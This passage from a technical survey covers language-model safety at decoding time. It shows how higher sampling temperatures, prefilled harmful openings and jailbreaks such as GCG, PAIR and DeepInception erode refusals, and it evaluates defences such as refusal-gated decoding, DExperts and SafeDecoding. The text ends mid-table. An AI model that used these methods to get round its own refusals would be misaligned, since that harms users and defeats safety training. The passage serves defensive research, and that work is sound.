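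The scores were also misleading about dialect. The researchers prompted their standard model with tweets in African-American English and in white-aligned English, the variety closer to the speech of white Americans. Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 72 percent of the African-American English prompts and 59 percent of the white-aligned prompts. Human raters saw almost no difference, giving average toxicity ratings of 0.11 and 0.10. They rated only 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect, so they could have missed a small difference.

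Xu and colleagues trace such errors to the examples from which detectors learn. Raters who don't know African-American English often mistake it for rudeness. Many toxic comments are also aimed at minorities, so a detector can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of toxicity. Any method that uses the detector to change a model's output then reproduces the same errors. One such method made GPT-2 worse at predicting harmless tweets, especially those that mentioned minority groups. Its perplexity rose by a factor of 4.3 on those tweets, compared with 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets.

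Comparisons across years are also unreliable, because Google has changed Perspective over time. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore reran all the older methods they compared with their own. Their 63.9 percent can't be compared directly with figures from 2020, which also came from different prompts and a different number of continuations.

Comparing two temperatures with the same detector is safer, since many of its errors affect both results alike. The two decoding studies from 2022 also took some precautions. Das and Balke hid group names before scoring the texts. Dhamala and colleagues worried that their classifiers might misjudge the clumsy text some settings produce, so they compared the classifiers' scores for 164 poor-quality texts with human labels. The correlation was 0.72 for regard and 0.51 for sentiment, so their finding that looser settings increased negative regard is better supported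 than the same finding for sentiment.

Comparisons of toxicity between groups are the least reliable. Akyürek and colleagues scored the same set of GPT-3 texts with two detectors. Texts about women scored 1.83 times as toxic as texts about men on one detector, but 0.85 times as toxic on the other, Perspective.

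## Tests of refusal at different temperatures

When a model trained to refuse gets a harmful request, a refusal is usually its most likely response. Random sampling can still produce an answer instead, and a higher temperature should make this more likely. Experiments on such models mostly confirm this, although the effect is often small at ordinary temperatures and is sometimes reversed. They also show that many failures remain under greedy decoding.

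### Why the opening words matter

Safety training can work mainly by changing how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model from Meta. It began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions, but only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. The base model had learned from ordinary writing that people who apologize for not helping seldom go on to help.

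A model can therefore become much safer just by learning a few opening words. To find out whether safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the trained model with its base version at each position in a set of harmful answers. They measured the difference between the two sets of next-token probabilities as

D = Σᵥ p_trained(v) × log( p_trained(v) / p_base(v) )

D, which is zero when the two models agree completely, was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

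Qi and colleagues trace this to the way developers train models. People who write example answers for training don't normally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model gets scores for its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no penalty for what it would write after one.

An invented example shows why this makes sampling risky. A user asks for a letter that will frighten the neighbour into moving away. The refusal starts with "I", at a probability of 0.99, and the letter starts with "Dear", at 0.01. After "Dear", the model writes a threatening letter 90 percent of the time:

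P(threatening letter) = P("Dear") × P(threats after "Dear") = 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009

At T = 2, the probability of "Dear" rises to about 0.09, and the probability of a threatening letter rises to about 0.08, even if nothing changes after the first word.

Further training can make it harder to weaken a model's refusals by changing its decoding settings. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples of refusals, mixed with ordinary requests to keep the model useful. In about half of the training draws, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The training cut the success rate of attempts to weaken refusals through decoding settings from 54.9 to 11.3 percent on one set of requests and from 84.3 to 1.0 percent on another.

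Newer models still begin refusals with standard phrases. Howard and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of its 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts with "I'm sorry, but I". The model's tendency to refuse is already present before it writes the first word. A simple classifier can use the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt to predict almost perfectly whether the greedy answer will be a refusal. Sampling can override this tendency by drawing a different word.

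At T = 2, 43 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's samples for those 91 prompts departed from the greedy answer within four tokens. Nearly half of these still matched a known refusal opening. Many of the others were probably refusals too, because the model also declines with sentences such as "I'm here to provide helpful and legal advice." On a larger set of harmful prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, the share of samples with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5 percent at T = 1 to 47.3 percent at T = 2, while the share that made sense and did not refuse rose only from 4.3 to 6.2 percent. A sample that departs from the usual opening can therefore become a harmful answer, but the model usually declines in other words.

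### Lost refusals at temperatures from 1 to 2

Those figures come from a much larger experiment in which Howard and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 2,650 prompts, of which 1,300 should be refused and 1,350 should be answered. Each model answered every prompt ten times at each of three temperatures (1, 1.5 and 2), for a total of more than half a million answers of up to 128 tokens. Three classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful, and a separate program flagged garbled text.

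The researchers recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then counted how many sampled answers to those prompts were still refusals. At T = 2, 91.9 percent were, on average. The figure ranged from 84.0 percent for Qwen3.8-27B on the WildJailbreak prompt collection to 97.9 percent for Gemma-4-12B on another collection, JailbreakBench.

The risk looks greater if a user can ask again. This table gives the share of refused prompts for which at least one of the ten samples made sense and was not a refusal. The last column gives the share with a remedy that first checks for a greedy refusal.

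| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 2 with greedy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

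The rates at T = 1 matter most in practice, since few services run at T = 2. Even at T = 1, ten attempts got past 3 to 17 percent of the refusals. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, was no safer than the small ones.

The lost refusals were concentrated in a minority of prompts, and most refusals were stable even at T = 2. If every sample had the same 8 percent chance of losing the refusal, 57 percent of prompts would lose it at least once in ten samples. The observed shares are all much lower. Part of the gap arises because the 8 percent includes garbled answers, which the table leaves out, but these were rare.

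Temperature had little effect on prompts that the models answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At T = 2, between 0.7 and 1.4 percent of the samples for these prompts were harmful, and classifier errors may account for some of those.

The results also depend on truncation. Six of the models ran with the top-p and top-k values their developers ship or recommend. With its default of top-p = 0.9, Llama-3.1-8B produced garbled text in 70.5 percent of answers at T = 1.5 and in nearly all at T = 2, so Howard and colleagues gave it p-less sampling, which kept its text readable. Better truncation makes high temperatures usable, which creates a safety problem that garbled text would have hidden.

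### Gains that offset some of the losses

Counting only lost refusals misses the cases where sampling produces a refusal but greedy decoding would have complied, as can happen in the earlier example of a request with a refusal probability of 0.40. Howard and colleagues' appendix shows the net effect, because it gives the share of all harmful prompts that each model refused.

On the 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 73.7 percent under greedy decoding and 71.9 percent at T = 2. However, at T = 2 it still refused only about 92 percent of the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. Those repeat refusals account for about 68 percent of all the prompts, so the other four points must come from prompts that it did not refuse under greedy decoding. On one of the three collections, Gemma-4-E2B refused slightly more harmful prompts at T = 2 (about 85 percent) than under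 greedy decoding (83.5 percent).

Scores on WildJailbreak fell for all seven models, by 1.2 to 9.6 points. Qwen3.8-27B's score fell the most, from 88.3 to 78.7 percent. Some of this drop came from garbled answers, which count as failures in this comparison and were most common for this model.

The net rate describes how often a service refuses if it receives each request once. The figures for ten samples are more relevant if a user keeps regenerating the answer, because that user needs only one lost refusal.

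### Checking for a refusal before sampling

Because refusals have recognizable openings, software can look for one before it starts to sample. Howard and colleagues call their version refusal-gated decoding. It works as follows:

1. Start an answer with greedy decoding.
2. After each token, compare the text with a list of refusal openings for that model. An unfinished match, such as "I", is enough to continue.
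3. If the text stops matching, throw it away and sample a new answer from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
4. If the text keeps matching, finish the answer greedily and return it.

The list combines common phrases with others learned from each model's own refusals. If the greedy answer to the letter request begins "I'm sorry, but I", the user gets that refusal at any temperature. If the user asks for a poem about the dog, the greedy answer stops matching the list almost at once, and the model samples a poem as usual. Since the software discards the greedy tokens, the check doesn't change the probabilities of the possible poems.

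Of the requests refused under greedy decoding, 91.9 percent on average were still refused at T = 2, and the method raised this to 98.3 percent. For requests that the model answered, it lengthened the typical wait by 2.2 to 4.3 percent. Generating a full greedy answer first would have kept about as many refusals but nearly doubled the wait.

The remaining losses come mostly from refusals with unusual openings. The check failed to recognize about a fifth of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, many of which began by changing the subject or objecting to the request. Sampling then turned about a fifth of these unrecognized refusals into answers that did not refuse, so the model lost 4.3 percent of its refusals overall. Answers that sound willing at first and decline later account for few of the losses, since Howard and colleagues found only 31 of them among 8,512 greedy refusals.

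The method can't stop the model from answering a harmful request that it already answers under greedy decoding. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about a quarter of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts under greedy decoding, and about the same share at T = 2 with the check in place. The researchers leave those cases to training or a separate moderation layer.

The check also preserves mistaken refusals. Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6 percent of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts with ordinary sampling at T = 2 but only 68.5 percent with the check. Ordinary sampling had sometimes produced answers to harmless requests that the model would otherwise have refused, and the check restored those refusals.

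### Why other sweeps give different results

Four other studies varied the temperature over lower ranges. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models after a new kind of safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models after further training on harmless questions and answers. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) used requests about fraud, market abuse and other financial wrongdoing. *The Instability of Safety* focused on how often a model changes its decision when given the same prompt again.

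| Study | Models | Temperatures | Prompts | Answers per prompt at each temperature | Judge | Effect of a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | 7 | 0, 1, 1.5, 2 | 2,650 | 10 (1 at T = 0) | Majority of three classifiers | More lost refusals in every model |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | A range, with a marked change above 0.8 | 313 and 250 | Not stated | GPT-4o-mini | More failures, especially on the harder prompts |
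| Fraser and colleagues | 2, each retrained many times | 0, 0.7 | 440 | 1 from each of five retrained versions | A retrained Mistral model | More harm from Llama, no clear change for Mistral |
| Dimino and colleagues | 9 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 989 | No repeats reported | Majority of three models | Slightly more harm from eight models, less from one |
| *The Instability of Safety* | 4 | 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1 | 876 | 5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku or Llama 3.1 70B | Less consistent decisions, but lowest compliance at T = 1 |

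The range of temperatures explains part of the difference. Fraser and colleagues went no higher than T = 0.7 and also used min-p = 0.1. If the software applies temperature first, as it usually does, this combination removes every token whose original probability was less than about a fifth of the top token's. For example, if a refusal opening had a probability of 0.60, a compliant opening with a probability of 0.10 could never be sampled. Howard and colleagues used temperatures at which far less likely openings can appear.

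The difficulty of the prompts matters too. Chen and colleagues found that temperature had a stronger effect than top-p or top-k, and that failures rose markedly above T = 0.8 on WildJailbreak, whose prompts often disguise a harmful request. The models kept refusing more reliably on the plainer requests in StrongReject. This fits how sampling works, since a model is more likely to comply by chance when refusal is only slightly more probable than compliance.

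Many of the models in the financial test already refused few prompts with greedy decoding, so refusals had little room to fall. At that setting, the models gave harmful answers to between 53.3 and 91.7 percent of the prompts. The researchers had added a standing instruction that encouraged frank explanations of financial crime, which helps explain the high rates. Eight of the nine rates rose between T = 0 and T = 1, by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-32B's rate, for example, rose from 87.4 to 90.1 percent.

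A rise in compliance at higher temperatures is slightly surprising for a model that already complies with most requests, because a higher temperature should sometimes turn compliance into refusal. The rise may occur because a compliant response can begin in many ways and a refusal in only a few, as in the earlier example where greedy decoding produced a refusal to a request that the model mostly complied with at T = 1.

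Qwen3-8B's rate fell instead, from 86.7 percent at T = 0 to 84.2 percent at T = 1. Dimino and colleagues suggest that random choices made this small model's answers less coherent and so less useful to an attacker. Another possible cause is that the model refused more often. The drop may also be partly chance, because 2.5 points is only about 25 of 989 answers, and the researchers report no repeated samples to show how much the rate varies from run to run. The eight rates that rose are together stronger evidence than any single change.

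Fraser and colleagues measured this variation by retraining each model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They used two sets of harmless examples. For the Llama-based models, average harmfulness was always higher at T = 0.7 than at T = 0, but the ranges for the five versions overlapped considerably. After four rounds of training on one of the datasets, one version of the Llama model complied with 73 percent of harmful requests and another with 82 percent. Someone who trained only one version could have reached the opposite conclusion about temperature.

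The Mistral-based models showed no discernible effect. The reason is unclear from the study because Mistral-7B differs from the Llama model in size, maker and original training. Retraining on harmless data made all the models substantially more harmful at both temperatures, so a low temperature did not restore the refusals that retraining had weakened.

Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off for the models that offer it, so the refusal had to come at the start of the answer. Before applying their own safety training, Chen and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. It failed to refuse 70.9 percent of StrongReject prompts when it reasoned first and 3.1 percent when it didn't. A test with reasoning off may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves with reasoning on.

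Greedy decoding offers weak protection against a user who keeps rephrasing a request. Dimino and colleagues let an automated attacker rephrase its requests over several turns while the tested models used greedy decoding. The failure rate of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B reached 95.9 percent by the fifth round, compared with 53.3 percent for single requests at T = 0 and 53.9 percent at T = 1.

### When a lost refusal does no harm

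A test that counts lost refusals can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because models also refuse harmless requests. In Howard and colleagues' test, Gemma-4-E2B refused 1,313 prompts under greedy decoding, including 228 that it should have answered. If sampling turns one of those 228 refusals into a helpful answer, the model has improved, but the share of refusals kept goes down.

An answer to a harmful request can also be harmless. The model might write a mild story when the user wanted an abusive one, or give general advice instead of instructions. Howard and colleagues took ten samples at T = 2 for each of the 31 prompts whose answers sounded willing and then declined. Of these 310 samples, 104 were coherent non-refusals, but the classifiers judged only 31 to be harmful. Fraser and colleagues also give an example of an essentially harmless answer that their judge counted as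 fulfilling a request for hate speech.

People disagree about whether a model should refuse some requests, such as those for copyrighted text. These were by far the least stable requests in *The Instability of Safety*. For 89 percent of them, Llama 3.1 8B's most common decision accounted for fewer than 16 of 20 answers. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was that unstable. Averaging over both kinds of request would make it seem that temperature makes refusals of dangerous requests unreliable, when much of the variation comes from requests to reproduce a book or a song.

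The measured instability also depends on how responses are categorized. *The Instability of Safety* labeled each response as refusal, compliance or limited help with warnings. With these labels, 24.9 percent of prompts got responses in more than one category across the temperatures and seeds. When limited help counted as refusal, the figure fell to 11.4 percent.

### When garbled text looks safe

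Very high temperatures can make a model seem safer by leaving it unable to answer coherently. Garbled text can't help anyone break the law, so a judge that checks for useful instructions will pass it. Llama-3.1-8B with its default top-p would have had a very high safety score at T = 2, because 99.97 percent of its text was garbled. Howard and colleagues avoided this problem by putting garbled answers in a separate category.

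The same problem may affect the low compliance at T = 1 in *The Instability of Safety*. Only 3.0 percent of answers fully complied, the lowest rate of the four temperatures. Yet decisions were also least consistent at T = 1, where an average of 19.4 percent of prompts got different labels across the five seeds, compared with 7.8 percent at T = 0. The study suggests that less coherent answers may explain the drop in compliance. This is plausible because it used no truncation, but it did not count garbled answers separately. A developer can check by measuring how well the model answers harmless questions at the same temperature. If those answers are also incoherent, the low rate of harm is not a sign of better judgement.

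Howard and colleagues stopped every answer at 128 tokens, so their test could miss harmful instructions that come later. *The Instability of Safety* allowed 512 tokens.

### Differences between judges

The choice of judge can change the measured rate by more than the temperature does. Chen and colleagues compared four language models as judges of whether an answer was a successful attack. They had no human labels, so they used the majority verdict of the four judges as the standard. GPT-4o-mini caught nearly all the successful attacks, but 23 percent of the answers it flagged were not successful attacks by that standard. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly flagged few answers but missed 24 percent of the successful attacks. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for their temperature sweep and a different judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, for their main results, so the two sets of failure rates are not directly comparable.

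A judge model can also give different labels to identical text. In *The Instability of Safety*, Qwen 2.5 produced exactly the same text with all five seeds at T = 0 for 154 prompts. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1 and gave mixed labels for nine of them, so some of the apparent instability at T = 0 came from the judge. Running the judge with greedy decoding would remove much of this noise, though it wouldn't make the labels more accurate.

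A comparison with human labels suggests that Howard and colleagues' panel of classifiers was reasonably accurate. Three of the researchers labelled 50 answers without seeing the panel's votes, and the panel matched their majority label on 45. In the other five cases, the panel labelled the answer a refusal and most of the researchers did not. Two of these answers were about fictional subjects, such as Sherlock Holmes's medical records. If the panel makes the same kind of mistake elsewhere, it will miss some cases where a model stopped refusing, but 50 answers are too few to estimate how many.

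### How many answers a test needs

At T = 0, one answer per prompt is usually enough to test refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B, *The Instability of Safety* found that a single greedy answer matched the most common decision over five seeds 98.7 percent of the time. At T = 1, a single answer matched it 90.3 percent of the time, and even three answers matched it only 94.8 percent of the time. Comparisons that use one answer per prompt at every temperature are therefore least reliable at high temperatures, where refusals are most likely to fail.

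Agreement with the most common decision is also a lenient standard for safety. If a model refuses a request four times out of five, its most common decision is to refuse, but a user still has a one in five chance of getting something else. Rarer failures take many more samples to detect. A test needs about 300 independent answers to have a 95 percent chance of catching a failure that occurs 1 percent of the time.

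## Decoding guided by a model of harm

Refusal-gated decoding preserves the refusals a model already gives, but it can't add new ones. Adding one requires an estimate of how likely a text is to turn out harmful, which temperature and truncation don't use. Guided decoding gets this estimate from a second source, such as a toxicity classifier or a safety-tuned model, and uses it to change the token probabilities. It can therefore rank a harmless token above a harmful one that was originally more probable. In experiments, this has greatly reduced toxic text and successful attacks, but it usually requires extra computation, and some versions make the model refuse many harmless requests.

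### The reweighting rule

The aim is for the model to write as it normally would, except that the text is safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, turns this into an equation for a whole text x:

P(x | safe) = P(x) × P(safe | x) / P(safe)

P(x) is the model's probability for the text, and P(safe | x) is the probability that the text is safe. P(safe) is the same for every text, so it only rescales the results.

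A decoder picks tokens, not whole texts, so it needs a version of the rule for a single step:

P(token | text so far, safe) ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(safe | text so far + token)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the decoder rescales the products to add up to 1. Park and colleagues derived the same formula for grammars, with "valid" in place of "safe". With a perfect guide, choosing one token at a time would give each whole text the same probability as the rule for whole texts. This is because rescaling divides each step by P(safe | text so far), which cancels the safety factor of the step before when all the steps are multiplied together.

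Take the angry letter that has reached "You are an". The safety estimates here are invented:

| Next token | Model's probability | Chance that the finished letter is harmless | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.06 |
| awful | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.18 |
| angel | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.252 | 0.76 |
| id | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

A ban on "idiot" left "awful" as the most likely next word. The guide makes "angel" the most likely, and it also lowers the probability of "id", which would likely have been followed by "iot".

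### Classifiers for unfinished text

The guide has to judge a text that doesn't exist yet. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a classifier to do this:

1. Collect finished texts, each with a label for the property of interest.
2. Cut each text after every token, and give every fragment the label of the whole text.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from a fragment.
4. During decoding, take the model's 200 most probable next tokens, score the text with each one added, multiply by the model's probabilities and rescale.

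Because the labels describe finished texts, the classifier learns where a fragment is likely to lead. In one test, GPT-2 had to complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets in ten syllables. One line had to rhyme with "fear", and "clear" would have made sense as the eighth syllable. The guided model wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth. The guided model met every requirement in 44 percent of couplets, compared with 21 percent for a version of GPT-2 with further training and none for GPT-2 alone. Yang and Klein tested verse, topic and formality, not toxicity. They warn that the method can't guarantee that text will have the desired property, because the classifier is only an approximation.

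An ordinary classifier has to process every candidate token separately, which is slow for a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this by using a language model as the classifier. They train it on online comments, each of which starts with a code for "toxic" or "non-toxic". At each step the software runs this model twice on the text so far, once with each code, and gets two probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. If both codes are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule then gives

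P(non-toxic | text) = P(text | non-toxic) / [P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic)]

where "text" includes the candidate token. (In practice they also adjust for length.) The decoder raises this number to a power above 1, to strengthen its effect, and multiplies it by the main model's probability. It also removes some of the tokens that score worst.

A guide model with 345 million parameters steered a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. On a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), human raters gave GPT-2's unguided text an average of 1.45 and the guided text 1.17. They also rated the guided text slightly higher for linguistic quality (3.44 out of 4, compared with 3.23). The test covered only 100 samples per model.

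### An expert and an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, do without an explicit probability of safety. They train one copy of GPT-2 on toxic comments, the anti-expert, and another on non-toxic comments, the expert. At each step they add the difference between the two copies' logits to the main model's logit:

zᵢ becomes zᵢ + α × (zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)

Here zᵢ⁺ comes from the expert, zᵢ⁻ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. The formula multiplies each token's probability by (pᵢ⁺/pᵢ⁻)^α and then rescales the results. It resembles classifier-free guidance, but it contrasts two trained models instead of one model with and without the prompt.

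With invented probabilities for the same letter:

| Next token | Main model | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Result at α = 1 | Result at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| awful | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| angel | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| id | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.003 | <0.001 |

The software applies top-p to the main model's probabilities first, so the experts can't bring back tokens from the incoherent tail. For the same reason, they can't prevent harm if every remaining token leads to it.

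Liu and colleagues compared the early methods on 10,000 harmless prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, using α = 2 for their own method. Toxicity probability is again the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25. Perplexity, measured with a larger GPT-2 model, is a rough guide to fluency, and lower is usually better.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
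| GPT-2 Large, no guide | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| The non-toxic expert by itself | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, both, large | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The expert does little by itself, so most of the benefit comes from the contrast between the two copies. Both have learned to write like people in a comment section, and the subtraction cancels what they have in common. Experts based on the smallest GPT-2 did as well as the large ones, and about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training were enough to match GeDi. The large experts also cut the toxicity probability of a small GPT-3 model from 51.5 to 11.1 percent.

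These figures date from 2021 and were measured on base models with Perspective. Jigsaw supplied both Perspective and the comments that trained the experts, so any errors the two share would make DExperts look better than it is. Human raters also judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 more often than the reverse, by 10 percentage points, and rated the two equally fluent.

The results for PPLM show the risk of relying on a single study. PPLM uses a classifier to adjust the main model's internal state before each token. This slow method worked best in the original *RealToxicityPrompts* experiment but had almost no benefit in Liu and colleagues' experiment. They used a larger GPT-2 and had to retrain the classifier to fit it, so the benefit of a guide may not carry over from one model to the next.

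### Value functions and choosing among finished answers

Harm is often a matter of degree, and a judge may give a score instead of a yes or no. A value function predicts the average score that the model's finished answers would get if it continued from a given fragment. To train one, a developer has the model write many answers, scores them, and teaches a second model to predict the scores from the fragments. Controlled decoding then reweights each token by its value V:

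p′ᵢ ∝ pᵢ × exp(λ × V(text so far + token i))

If the values are the last letter's chances of ending harmlessly and λ is 3, the odds of "angel" over "idiot" rise by a factor of about 13. A larger λ gives safety more weight relative to the model's usual way of writing.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) instead uses the value as a cut-off, sampling only from tokens whose value exceeds a threshold, much as min-p drops tokens whose probability is too low. In the letter, a threshold of 0.5 would leave only "angel", while 0.1 would leave "awful" and "angel" with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, because the remaining tokens keep their original proportions. The paper reports that this method produced safer and more helpful text than other steering methods on several datasets, and text closer to the original model's.

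In the simplest design, the model writes several complete answers, a judge scores each one, and the user sees only the best. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.40. If it writes five answers, the chance that all of them comply is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, and with ten it is 0.6 percent. Drawing more answers reduces the risk here, although it increases the risk when users see every answer. The method needs a temperature above zero so that the answers differ.

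The judge's mistakes limit how much drawing more answers can help. Suppose an attack leaves only one answer in a hundred harmless, and the judge gives the top score to 5 percent of the harmful ones. Among a hundred answers, about one harmless and five harmful ones would share the top score, so the user would get a harmful answer about five times in six.

### SafeDecoding

Chat models already refuse most plainly harmful requests, so later work concentrated on jailbreaks, requests worded to get around safety training. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed that when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most probable first token, tokens that begin a refusal are still among the most probable. A guide can move a refusal token into first place, which no temperature setting can do.

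To build the guide, they had the model answer 36 harmful requests from 18 categories, used GPT-4 to keep only the answers that refused, and trained a copy of the model on those. Decoding then works as follows:

1. Run the original model and the trained copy on the text so far.
2. Find tokens that both rank highly, extending the two lists until they share at least five.
3. Score each shared token as p + α × (p_copy − p), with α = 3.
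4. Pick a token from the rescored list.
5. Do the same for the second token, then let the original model finish by ordinary decoding.

Suppose that, for a jailbreak version of the request for a frightening letter, the original model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.70 and "I" 0.10, while the trained copy gives them 0.10 and 0.80. "Dear" scores 0.70 + 3 × (0.10 − 0.70) = −1.10, and "I" scores 0.10 + 3 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 2.20, so the answer begins with "I" and probably becomes a refusal. For a harmless request, the two models mostly agree, so the scores stay close to the original probabilities.

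The guide stops after two tokens because guiding the whole answer could make it overcautious and slow to generate. Two tokens can be enough because older chat models relied heavily on their opening words to refuse.

Xu and colleagues tested six attacks, and the table shows success rates for three. GCG adds a string of text found by automated search, PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request, and DeepInception uses a ready-made template.

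| Attack | Vicuna-7B | With SafeDecoding | Llama-2-7B-Chat | With SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored from 1 to 10, Vicuna fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama-2 from 6.38 to 6.07. Time per token rose by 7 percent for Vicuna and 3 percent for Llama-2. Attacks still succeeded slightly more often as top-p rose, because higher values let back in harmful tokens whose probability had been lowered.

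The success rates are imperfect because the researchers counted an attack as failed if the answer contained a standard refusal phrase. In 31 of 250 responses, the model refused at first and then agreed, and this method would count those responses as safe. Such miscounting can't explain most of the gain, though, because GPT-4 also rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and Vicuna's average under GCG fell from 4.7 to 1.12.

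### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

An attacker who can write the first words of the answer can make SafeDecoding almost useless. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, started answers to 330 harmful instructions with the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. With 20 tokens, Llama-2-7B produced a harmful answer 34.2 percent of the time without a defence and 34.6 percent with SafeDecoding.

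Their own method keeps the guide active throughout the answer. They train only TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on Qi and colleagues' examples of refusals that come after a harmful beginning. TinyLlama then guides models about 6 to 12 times its size.

A guide that small could make the large model less capable, so the method varies how much influence it has. It builds on speculative sampling, a way to speed up generation:

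1. The small model drafts three tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass.
2. The software combines the two models' probabilities, much as SafeDecoding does, and accepts drafted tokens that fit the combination.
3. After every seven tokens, it calculates the share that came from accepted drafts, called the match ratio.
4. If the ratio is high, the models agree and the request is probably harmless. The software then mostly chooses among tokens that both models rank highly, gives the small model little weight, and falls back on the large model's list if the shared one lacks its top choices.
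5. If the ratio is low, the small model may be trying to refuse while the large one complies. The software then allows the top tokens of either model and gives the small one more weight.

Allowing tokens from either model matters because the large model may give a refusal such a low probability that a list of only the tokens both models share would leave it out. The threshold starts at 0.6 and falls while the mode stays the same, because the models tend to agree more as the text gets longer.

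The table compares this method on Llama-2-7B with SafeDecoding and with giving the large model the same safety training directly. All results under attack use the attack with 20 harmful tokens. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Needless refusals are measured on XSTest, which includes harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | GSM8K score | Needless refusals | Time per token |
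|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 15.9% | 20.0% | 1.00 |
| SafeDecoding | 34.6% | 14.6% | 28.4% | 1.03 |
| Direct safety training | 4.5% | 11.6% | 29.6% | 1.00 |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | 5.8% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 0.89 |

The method was almost as safe as direct training, refused fewer harmless questions and ran faster than the undefended model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the rate of successful attacks from 49.8 to 5.9 percent and lowered the GSM8K mathematics score from 81.8 to 75.2. Direct training cut the attack rate to 1.5 percent but lowered the GSM8K score to 10.3. A drop that large suggests that this particular training went badly, so the result is weak evidence that guided decoding preserves ability better than training in general.

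The results for other models and attacks are less favourable. Llama-2-13B's mathematics score fell from 32.3 to 26.5, a larger loss than with SafeDecoding. On Vicuna, PAIR attacks still succeeded 18 percent of the time and GCG attacks 10 percent, compared with 4 and 0 percent under SafeDecoding. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because TinyLlama's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's. They tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

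### Needless refusals in recent comparisons

SafeDecoding looked nearly free of side effects in its original tests, which measured helpfulness on ordinary tasks. Howard and colleagues tried it in 2026 on Llama-3.1-8B at T = 2, with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones:

| Prompt collection | Harmful prompts refused, plain sampling | With SafeDecoding | Harmless prompts answered, plain sampling | With SafeDecoding |
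|---|---|---|---|---|
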